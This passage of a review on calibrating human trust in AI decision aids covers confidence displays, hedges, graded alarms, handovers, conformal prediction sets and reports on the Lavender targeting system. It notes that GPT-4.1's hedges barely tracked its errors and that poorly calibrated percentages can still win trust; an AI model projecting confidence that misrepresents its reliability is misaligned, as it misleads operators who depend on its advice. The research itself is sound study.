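| Both levels, equally often | 93% | 59% | 84.7% |

Confidence adds only about 2 percentage points because the aid is more likely to be right than wrong even at 60% confidence. The operator should check low-confidence advice more critically but still accept most of it. The students' choices shifted in the right direction, though the experiment could easily have missed a benefit this small.

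The icing aid that McGuirl and Sarter tested gave pilots a much stronger signal. According to the 2024 paper, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. A common strategy among the pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice. This was usually the right choice, although it meant rejecting the 25% that was correct.

The 2024 paper calls this a key difference between the two experiments, and it may explain why a confidence display helped the pilots but not the students. The paper also discusses earlier studies in which alarms with several levels helped people more than on/off alarms. Unlike the students, who had only one task, the participants in those studies had a second task, which may have left them less time to check the advice and made them depend more on the alarm's level.

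### When uncertainty should change the choice

An operator choosing between two plans needs to know whether the uncertainty could change which one is better. Suppose only arrival time matters, and Plan A should take 10 minutes and Plan B 15. Plan A is still faster if fog could delay it by up to 4 minutes, but Plan B might be faster if the delay could reach 8. If the fog would delay both plans equally, the operator can ignore it. A hollow circle that marks Plan A's time as uncertain doesn't show which of these cases applies.

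Confidence figures for whole plans can be hard to compare for a similar reason. Suppose Plan A has a 72% chance of success and Plan B 68%. If both depend on the same weather, the chances might break down like this:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both plans would succeed | 65% |
| Only Plan A would succeed | 7% |
| Only Plan B would succeed | 3% |
| Both plans would fail | 25% |

The choice affects the result in only 10% of cases, and Plan A is better in seven out of ten of those. An operator who has a separate reason to prefer Plan B, such as keeping a vehicle in reserve, lowers the chance of success by only 4 percentage points by choosing it. But if both plans are likely to fail together, the operator may need to ask for a third plan that doesn't depend on the weather.

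Cha and colleagues conclude from the follow-up experiment that marking an outcome as uncertain can help even without a number, especially if the display gives the reason for the uncertainty. The operator can then check that reason against other information. For example, if the agent has assumed a short search and an intelligence message reports that the missing man is hiding in a large building, the operator can tell that the assumption no longer holds.

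Extra detail is less useful when operators can't tell what it means. Bhaskara describes experiments by Wright and others in which an agent recommended new routes for a convoy. One display gave the reason for a recommendation, such as dense fog, and another also gave the time of the report. The researchers noted that the time seemed to create ambiguity for operators, and in some experiments the extra information made performance worse. A pilot who can estimate how far a storm has moved benefits from knowing the age of a weather-radar image, but an hour-old report of fog doesn't show whether the fog has cleared. A forecast of conditions at the time the convoy arrives would be more useful.

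### Reports from a robot during its mission

A robot can also display its expected results while a mission is under way. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues tested displays for a small ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. Forty-five students watched a simulated robot move along a route and answered questions about it. One group saw the robot's current status, and a second also saw the hazards and helpful terrain that affected its decisions. The third also saw its predicted status and uncertainty, with semi-transparent colours marking possible losses of fuel or other resources.

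Only the second group's trust rose between the start and end of the session. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the situation. The third group received predictions and uncertainty together, so the result can't show whether one cancelled out the benefit of the other.

A later experiment by Selkowitz and others compared displays with and without the robot's uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, participants understood the robot's situation better when they saw its reasons and predictions, but not when the display also included uncertainty. To show uncertainty, the display used symbols such as a solid red block beside a faded one, which meant that the robot would certainly use some of a resource and might use a moderate amount. Participants had to interpret this symbol in two steps while also watching for targets, so a simpler symbol might have worked better.

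Participants in these experiments monitored the robot but did not drive it, so the results don't show whether its predictions would help people take control at better moments. To decide when to take over, an operator has to compare the robot's chance of success with their own from the same point.

Suppose a robot starts with an 80% chance of completing a delivery, and an operator driving it remotely would have a 60% chance. Halfway through, the robot's chance drops to 50%. If the cause is a blocked path and the operator can see a way around it, the operator's chance may still be 60%, so taking over makes sense. If the cause is a low battery, the operator's chance may have fallen to 40%, so the robot should continue. An operator whose display shows only the drop to 50% can't tell which case applies.

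The comparison also has to allow for the time an operator needs to take control. An operator who needs a minute to understand the robot's surroundings should compare the robot's chance with their own as both will be a minute later. A useful warning therefore has to come before the robot's chance falls below the operator's, which requires forecasting how both will change.

### Why confidence in a plan is hard to check

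A plan is harder to check than a vehicle's label, which someone can confirm by inspecting the vehicle. The plan's result may come hours later, after the weather, the enemy's movements and other units' actions have affected it. The operator also sees few results. At two missions a day, it would take about four months to collect the roughly 250 independent outcomes needed to check an 80% figure to within 5 percentage points, and a software update could make the earlier results out of date.

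Operators also change the success rate by choosing which plans to run and by stepping in when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent shows 70% confidence for each of 100 plans, and exactly 70 would succeed if operators ran them all without interfering. The agent is calibrated, but its mission log may suggest otherwise:

| What operators do | Plans they run | Successes | Success rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
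| Approve every plan and never step in | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Reject 15 of the 30 bad plans | 85 | 70 | 82% |
| Also rescue 6 of the other 15 | 85 | 76 | 89% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that the agent was underconfident and might raise its displayed confidence from 70% to 89%. If operators then trusted the higher figure and stopped both screening plans and intervening, the success rate would fall back to 70%. To avoid this, developers need to log rejected plans and interventions as well as results.

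Rejections are also hard to judge because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected plan. If the operator chooses Plan B and it succeeds, Plan A might have succeeded too. Mercado and colleagues could count correct rejections because they had decided in advance which plan was right. In the field, a correct rejection can look the same as an unnecessary one. Operators who accept a bad plan may see it fail, but those who reject a good plan don't find out that it was good, so excessive caution may last longer than excessive trust.

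Developers can run both plans in a simulator, but if the agent used the same simulator to compute its confidence, any errors in the simulator will affect both the confidence estimate and the test. Developers can also check smaller predictions within each plan, such as arrival times and fuel use, which can be tested sooner and more often than the outcomes of whole missions. These checks can still miss problems that appear only at the end, such as when a search team arrives on time but looks in the wrong place.

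Training exercises allow a more direct test. When two plans look about equally good, the software can choose between them at random and tell the operator it did so. Over many exercises, this gives a fair record of how both kinds of plan perform in close decisions, provided the log separates missions where the operator stepped in. Few commanders would agree to test plans that operators reject at once, so this method provides little evidence about them.

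## When admitted uncertainty lowers trust

Developers have reason to worry about showing uncertainty at all, because an operator who keeps reading "60%" may stop using the agent. That trust may not return, since operators who reject a good plan seldom learn that it was good. Lower trust is useful when operators grow more doubtful only where the agent is weak, but if they grow more doubtful everywhere, they reject good advice along with bad.

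### Two ways for acceptance to fall

An average trust rating can look the same in both cases. Acceptance rates can separate them if the experimenter counts right and wrong outputs separately. Suppose the drone's classifier labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right:

| Soldier's response | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
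| No uncertainty shown | 90% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Doubt only where the aid is weak | 90% | 40% | 80% | 84% |
| Doubt everywhere | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |

The soldier accepts 80 labels in both lower rows and might give the aid the same reduced trust rating in each. But the display improved the soldier's decisions in one row and worsened them in the other.

Real results will be less tidy, but a useful display reduces operators' acceptance of wrong labels much more than their acceptance of right ones.

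### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured both rates in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 210 participants read recorded conversations in which GPT-4.1, a language model, chose a puzzle piece based on a person's description and placed it on a board. Participants said whether they would accept each choice if they were the describer. The model had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

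One group saw the model's original messages. A second also read a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups saw the description and, on some choices, a hedge (a phrase expressing doubt). For one of these groups, the researchers used the known answers to hedge about half of the wrong choices. For the other, they added a hedge wherever the model's stated probabilities were widely spread over the pieces. The last group saw the original messages and the board.

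| What people saw | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| Description | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| Description, hedges on wrong choices | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Description, hedges from the model's own estimate | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

The model sounded about equally unsure with both kinds of hedge. People accepted right choices 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones when the hedges were well placed, but only 10 points more often with the model's own hedges. The description alone produced a difference of about 21 points because it gave people something to check, and it did not make the model sound less confident.

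The model's hedges were barely better than chance at identifying wrong choices. Of the choices it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% if it had hedged at random. People accepted correct choices 49% of the time when the model hedged, but 87% of the time when the same choices came with only a description. When the model made an error without hedging, people accepted it slightly more often than with only a description (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance. The overall difference in acceptance between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence that such hedges do harm is only suggestive.

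The placement was poor partly because the model's uncertainty rose when an instruction was vague but hardly at all when several pieces looked alike, even though look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. With look-alike pieces, its confidence tended to shift to one of them instead of spreading over the group.

These hedges could do more harm with a more accurate agent. When an agent is wrong 64% of the time, almost any extra doubt improves people's decisions. If the agent were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would decide correctly in about 68% of cases with the original messages and 58% with the model's own hedges. Poelitz and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

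### A range costs less trust than a vague warning

Research on public statistics provides a larger body of evidence on how the wording of uncertainty affects trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, and others read that the true number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

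Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no uncertainty shown, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 respectively. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and such a sentence lowered it by 0.55. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but did not significantly change trust in it or in the statisticians.

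The numbers and the words differed in more than format. The sentence set no limits on the error, so readers had good reason to trust the figure less. A planning agent's message that "arrival time may vary" has the same fault, whereas an operator who sees "10 to 14 minutes" knows how much variation to allow for.

In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed the wording to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. These changes had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. People seem to have noticed the uncertainty but paid little attention to its size. Each person saw only one version and may not have known whether the range was wide, whereas an operator who sees many ranges from the same agent can compare them. Nobody in these experiments had to act on the figure. A range around a quantity is also more like an error ellipse than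 a classification with a confidence score, such as "hostile, 80%".

### Before and after a failure

An operator who has just seen an agent fail may distrust it more than its record justifies. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) studied this in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, using another camouflaged-soldier search. The students at first considered their automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

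Explaining an aid's errors once, in advance, can help people decide when to trust it only if they can recognise the cases the explanation applies to. For example, being told that the aid confuses shadows with people helps an operator who can see the shadow. Otherwise, the explanation mostly makes people more forgiving of errors, even when the aid deserves less trust.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested an admission of uncertainty before a failure and an apology after it. In the study, 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel watched first-person videos of two house searches. A different drone scouted ahead in each house and gave advice. One drone gave its certainty as a percentage, such as "clearance detected for this environment with 70% certainty", and the other reported only that the way was clear. On the second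 floor of each house the advice was wrong, and the viewer came upon a thief or a smoking bomb.

Admitting uncertainty raised trust overall. On a six-point scale, civilians rated the drone that gave percentages 3.62 and the one that didn't 3.36, while military participants rated them 3.54 and 3.35. Civilians' trust also fell less after wrong advice if the advice had come with a percentage. They had rated the two drones almost equally before the failure, but right after it they rated the one that gave percentages 0.43 points higher.

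The apology blamed a faulty camera reading and expressed regret. Civilians' trust then recovered by 0.80 points, compared with 0.34 without an apology. Neither the smaller fall in trust nor the benefit of the apology was statistically significant among military participants. Some of them said that soldiers often admit a misjudgement but rarely say "I am sorry". However, there is little evidence that the two groups differ. The test for the smaller fall gave p = 0.040 for civilians and p = 0.092 for military participants, and these values are too close to show a difference.

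An earlier experiment, *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, used a task resembling a shooter game, in which a robot failed to detect an approaching enemy. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues found that trust recovered significantly only if the robot's apology expressed regret, and recovered more if it also explained the error. Regret gives the operator no information about the reliability of the robot's next warning, but an explanation might if it reveals that the infrared camera is still faulty.

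A trust rating taken at the end of a session can miss changes in trust during it. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) therefore measured trust while people worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. Early drops reduced trust more than later ones, but ratings taken at the end did not show this difference. Showing people the robot's confidence changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of how much they trusted it.

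Telling people about an agent's limits before they start has had mixed results. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions from an AI that classifies skin lesions. One of five groups learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. This warning affected their ratings of individual predictions inconsistently and did not reliably change their trust in the system as a whole. The clearest difference was between this group and one that had received neither the warning nor example predictions, so the warning may not explain all of it.

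How closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance depended more on which set of 15 predictions they saw (about 31% of the variation) than on the introduction (about 3%). People did not become better calibrated over the 15 predictions, so a warning may need to appear with the prediction it applies to.

### When candour earns too much trust

People trusted Kox and colleagues' drone more when it stated percentages, but the researchers had scripted those percentages. An operator who sees one failure at 70% certainty can't tell whether a drone's percentages are well calibrated or meaningless. A developer could therefore gain operators' trust by displaying poorly calibrated percentages.

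Students also trusted a vehicle-planning agent's analysis most when the display included uncertainty, and people in a simulated automated car reported more trust when its lights indicated low reliability. Another risk, which the experiments on public statistics suggest, is that readers may barely notice the width of a range, so a developer could make it far too narrow without losing trust, at least until the errors show.

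An aid's good reputation can also inflate the effect of the confidence figure it displays. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students searched simulated radar images for enemy targets. An aid displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present, and these figures matched how often there was one. Half of the students read that the aid was highly advanced, and the others read that it was obsolete.

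Students reported more targets as the aid's confidence rose, as they should have. But when the images were poor and the aid showed 50%, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images and those with the "obsolete" one in 12.8, even though the percentage meant the same thing in both groups.

Spain and Bliss also treat a rise in false alarms as a drawback of displaying confidence. In poor images without a target, students reported one 81% of the time when the displayed confidence was 75% and 41% of the time when it was 25%. However, only 6 of the 24 images at 75% confidence lacked a target, compared with 18 at 25%, so the students made about five false alarms at 75% and seven at 25%. Reporting a target more readily when one is more likely is a sensible use of the score.

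A developer can test whether candour alone is raising trust by adding a group that sees the same scores shuffled among the cases. If trust also rises in that group, people are responding to the presence of the scores, not their content.

### Whether trust is worth measuring

Some of these results support measuring reliance and ignoring trust. Operators do good or harm through the advice they accept, and their trust ratings don't reliably show what they will accept. Fike, Wang and Bashir reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (2026) and concluded that reliance doesn't consistently fall when reported trust does. Their main evidence is one experiment by Klingbeil and others, in which people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings after the AI made errors.

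It's also unclear what the ratings measure. Ventura and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The three ratings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so people may have treated them as the same question.

Trust matters because it affects whether people use a system at all. Lee and See note that people tend to reject automation they don't trust. Most experiments can't show this rejection because the aid gives advice on every trial, whereas a soldier can switch it off. Fike and colleagues report that, in a study by Choudhury and Shamszare, trust strongly predicted continued use of ChatGPT, though this correlation doesn't establish whether trust kept people using it or use made them trust it.

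The invented figures in the first table illustrate how much switching off the aid would matter. Suppose soldiers without the aid are right 70% of the time. Selective doubt raises accuracy from 74% to 84% among those who keep the aid on. If a quarter of soldiers switched it off because of the uncertainty display, overall accuracy would still be 80.5%. Accuracy would fall below 74%, making the display not worthwhile, only if more than about 70% of soldiers switched the aid off. If the display made soldiers doubt everything, those who kept the aid on would be right only 68% of the time and would do better without it.

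Switching the aid off is also behaviour that software can log, so the disagreement is partly about how long researchers observe people. Researchers can see which advice people accept in an hour in a laboratory, but they need weeks of normal duty to see whether people still open the application. During those weeks, a falling trust rating could warn a developer that people are about to give up on the aid. But the rating is a bad target, because an apology or a flattering description can raise it without improving the aid.

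In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) make a broader objection, which also applies to measures of reliance. They argue that trust calibration suits problems whose goals, options and right answers are known. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in fog, with a storm coming. An AI correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, and the hiker takes it, slips on wet ground and is hurt. The AI deserved trust about which path was shorter, but that trust has no bearing on whether to wait, turn back or ask someone, which the hiker also had to decide.

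Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they acknowledge that it is hard to judge a decision by its process when the outcome is bad. Their distinction limits what the acceptance table can show, because an experimenter may have no agreed way to sort some recommendations into right and wrong. For example, whether a drone should spend the afternoon following a vehicle depends on what else it could be doing and what the commander wants.

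## Turning confidence into alerts, handovers and abstentions

An operator has to notice a displayed confidence figure, interpret it and decide whether to act. Software can do part of that work by comparing the figure with a threshold and responding in a fixed way. This can save attention, since a live display, such as the heartbeat in Kunze and colleagues' car, takes up attention even when nothing is wrong. But automating the response also hides information from the operator, and someone has to choose the threshold in advance.

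### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has several levels, rather than just on and off. For example, Du and colleagues explain that "caution" and "warning" can both mean that a target is present, with "warning" used when the probability is higher. An operator can then respond at once to a strong alert and finish another task before looking into a weak one.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested this idea in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target. They also watched a small display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles, helped by an automated alert that was right about 75% of the time. In some sessions the alert had only two levels, on and off, while in others it also had a middle level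 for aircraft that would pass just inside or just outside the limit.

The middle level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots who had it tracked about 7% worse, and they responded to conflicts faster when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard. In the second experiment, the three-level alert made pilots less accurate when tracking was hard.

The paper's event counts suggest a reason. The table shows how often an aircraft really was on a conflicting path after each signal.

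| Signal | Experiment 1, two levels | Experiment 1, three levels | Experiment 2, two levels | Experiment 2, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alert | 78% | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| Weak alert | – | 48% | – | 50% |
| Silence | 29% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

The strong alert was hardly more reliable than the on/off alert, and the weak one was right only about half the time, so pilots had to check the traffic display anyway. In the first experiment, adding the middle level also raised the number of alerts from 46 to 58 in a run of about 80 aircraft. A graded alarm might do better if its levels differed more. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and others in which a graded alarm helped people respond to alerts when tracking was difficult.

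Lowering the alert threshold mattered more than adding an alert level. The on/off alert produced ten misses and ten false alarms per run in the first experiment, and four misses and sixteen false alarms in the second. Pilots in the second experiment detected conflicts far more accurately and tracked better. The researchers could not fully explain the gain in accuracy, and the two experiments used different pilots. But pilots have less need to keep checking the traffic when they can trust that no alert means no conflict. Wickens and Colcombe warn against lowering the threshold much further, because conflicts are rare in real flight and most alarms would then be false.

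People tend to ignore an alarm after too many false alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) found that a more transparent system may reduce this effect. People in that experiment controlled four simulated drones and looked for threats in their images, according to *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Du and colleagues list this experiment among those in which people trusted and depended on alerts more when the alerts signalled a higher likelihood.

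A false "caution" may reduce trust less than a false "danger" because "caution" already implies doubt. But Yang and colleagues' finding concerns trust, whereas Wickens and Colcombe measured how well people did both tasks. Operators could keep trusting an alarm that doesn't improve their decisions.

With either kind of alarm, the developer usually sets the levels, and the operator can't see how close a case came to the next level.

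### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

Software can also alert operators only when they seem to rely on the agent too much or too little. It can't observe trust directly, so *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) infers it from the operator's choices. An operator who gives a task to the agent presumably thinks the agent is more likely to succeed. If the software estimates that the operator would do better, it treats the choice as a sign of over-trust. It treats doing a task by hand as a sign of under-trust when it estimates that the agent would do better. The software therefore needs to estimate both the agent's and the operator's chances of success under the current conditions.

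Okamura and Yamada tested the method with people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, they either relied on the drone's automatic inspection or examined the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm reduced this to 50%. People who examined the images themselves were right 85–90% of the time during the storm. An indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

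Participants in four groups received a cue if they chose automatic inspection at two of the last three checkpoints during the storm. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, cartoon eyes on the drone or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cue.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy, storm |
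|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Sentence | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The group without a cue could see the reliability indicator but did not significantly change its behaviour. All four cues led people to inspect more images themselves. Accuracy did not differ significantly, though people who saw the sentence were significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. The analysis excludes 78 of the 194 participants because they strayed too far from the route to finish in time.

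The experiment doesn't show that the timing of the cues mattered. Manual inspection was the better choice throughout the storm, so cues at random moments might have worked just as well. The sentence was also close to an instruction, so people may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone.

Differences in feedback may explain why the indicator failed while a live confidence display helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots. The pilots could feel whether a response was working, but the drone users had only a few checkpoints in the storm and nobody told them the right answers.

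Operators may also have good reasons to choose the less accurate option, such as saving time. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15. They suggest multiplying the operator's estimated chance of success by a factor below 1 when the operator has something else to do. Setting that factor means deciding how much accuracy to give up to save the operator's time.

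Other researchers estimate trust without waiting for a bad choice. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) simulates how a drone operator decides whether to rely on an automated assistant. Guo and Yang predict trust from the agent's record. In their model, trust is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where each success adds a fixed amount to *a* and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, amount to *b*. These amounts differ from person to person.

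Suppose a starts at 60 and b at 40, each success adds 20 to a, and each failure adds 50 to b. Trust starts at 60%, and the next result either raises it to 67% or lowers it to 40%. If the agent is right 80% of the time, the operator's trust eventually settles at about 62%. Software could use such a forecast to spot under-trust early, but it depends on the operator seeing every success and failure.

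If prompts replace the indicator, the operator can no longer watch conditions change. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a headset display for pilots whose aircraft flies a dogfight on its own. It shows the aircraft's status (offensive, neutral or defensive) and its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Some pilots wanted to see the status only when it was defensive. That would clear the view for most of the fight, but a pilot who had not seen the aircraft losing its advantage would have less time to prepare to take over.

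### Handing over or asking for help

An agent can act alone when its confidence is high and hand the case to a person when it is low. The best threshold depends on how likely that person is to be right. If the operator would be right 85% of the time, and each interruption does 5% as much harm as a mistake, the agent should hand over cases in which its own chance of being right is below 80%. If fog reduces the operator's accuracy to 60%, the threshold should drop to 55%. If it stayed at 80%, the agent would hand over some cases that it was more likely than the operator to get right.

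*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme by Babbar and others in which the software learns how well a particular expert performs and hands over a case when the expert is likely to be more accurate than the software. The developer needs a record of that expert's past decisions, which may not reflect how the expert performs when tired.

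Handover also changes what operators learn about the agent. Suppose the drone's classifier labels 1,000 vehicles. It is right on 97% of the 850 above the threshold and would have been right on 60% of the 150 it hands over. Operators who see only those 150 will think the classifier is much worse than it is. About 26 mistakes remain among the vehicles that nobody checks. Sending operators a random 5% of the high-confidence cases would add about 42 checks and catch only one or two of these mistakes. Over many missions, though, these checks would show whether the 97% still held.

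Some systems hide the cases that operators aren't asked to check. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a study of subway security, compares two-level and four-level alarms with a design that hides images classified as safe and so prevents operators from spotting any weapons in them.

Low-confidence cases also tend to arrive together, because conditions such as fog affect every image. If the drone classifies 100 vehicles an hour and hands over 15% of them, the operator gets one about every four minutes. If fog pushes half of the 100 below the confidence threshold, the operator gets one every 72 seconds. A commander could reduce the load by lowering the threshold, but the agent would then act alone on weaker evidence just when conditions were worst. The agent could instead abstain by leaving a vehicle unlabelled until someone is free, as long as the operator doesn't take the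 missing label as a sign that the vehicle is harmless.

### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction is a way to display several labels when one would be too uncertain. The set contains the right label at a rate that the developer chooses, such as 90%. Cresswell and colleagues describe the standard method, which works as follows for the drone:

1. The developer collects vehicles with known labels, for example 99 of them, and runs the classifier on each.
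2. For each vehicle, software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. The software sorts the scores and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.90.
4. For a new vehicle, the display shows every label with a score of 0.90 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 10%.

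The method works if the new vehicle is no different from the other 99 cases, because its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right label. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, although poor ones make the sets larger.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. A new sensor, a different mix of vehicles or an opponent's decoys would break this assumption. Selecting which cases people see can also break it. Cresswell and colleagues point out that Babbar and others chose the images for their experiment by hand, which invalidated the guarantee. If a headquarters forwards only puzzling contacts to a soldier, the 90% guarantee no longer applies to the contacts the soldier sees.

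The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. If 5% of vehicles are friendly, the sets could omit the right label for every friendly vehicle and still reach 90%, provided they contained it for about 95% of the others. A developer can calibrate each type of vehicle separately, but this takes more labelled examples of the rare types.

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets with 450 people on three tasks: recognising objects, identifying emotions in online comments and classifying names in sentences. People received no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set to contain the right label about equally often, but the conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels. On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels, but they did not become consistently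 faster.

Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label. But on two of the three tasks, people with conformal sets did worse than the model's top answer alone. No group saw that answer with a confidence percentage, so the experiment doesn't show that a soldier would do better with a set than with "hostile, 80%".

A prediction set omits the probability of each label. The drone's classifier gave its vehicle 80% for hostile, 11% for friendly and 9% for neutral, so the display would show "hostile or friendly". It would show the same for a vehicle with 48%, 45% and 7%. A soldier who may fire only above a certain probability can't tell from the set whether the vehicle meets that threshold. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the similar point that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. But a soldier is less likely to overlook the word "friendly"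 than an 11% probability.

The developer usually chooses how often the set must contain the correct label, such as 90% of the time. A higher rate gives larger sets, which leave more of the decision to the operator. Straitouri and others, discussed by Cresswell and colleagues, propose letting experts choose only from the set. Software would search for the rate that makes the experts most accurate. Under this design, an expert who recognised a vehicle could not give the correct label if the set left it out.

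### A cut-off that moves

Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli military system, show how much can depend on who controls a threshold. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the number of people marked as militants depended on where the military set the threshold and peaked at 37,000. One said officers used a lower threshold on days when they were short of targets. According to the report, a manual check of several hundred names had found about 90% of them correct, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike.

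The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, so the accounts remain in dispute.

If the officers' account is right, the 90% applied only to the cut-off in force when the military checked the names. Lowering the cut-off adds people with weaker evidence against them than those already on the list. Suppose a list holds 1,000 names and 10% are wrong. If a lower cut-off adds 500 names and 30% of those are wrong, the list's error rate rises to about 17%. An officer who receives a name without its score can't tell whether it was one of the original 1,000 or the added 500. The military would have to check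 a sample of the added names after each change to avoid applying the earlier accuracy figure to names it hadn't checked.
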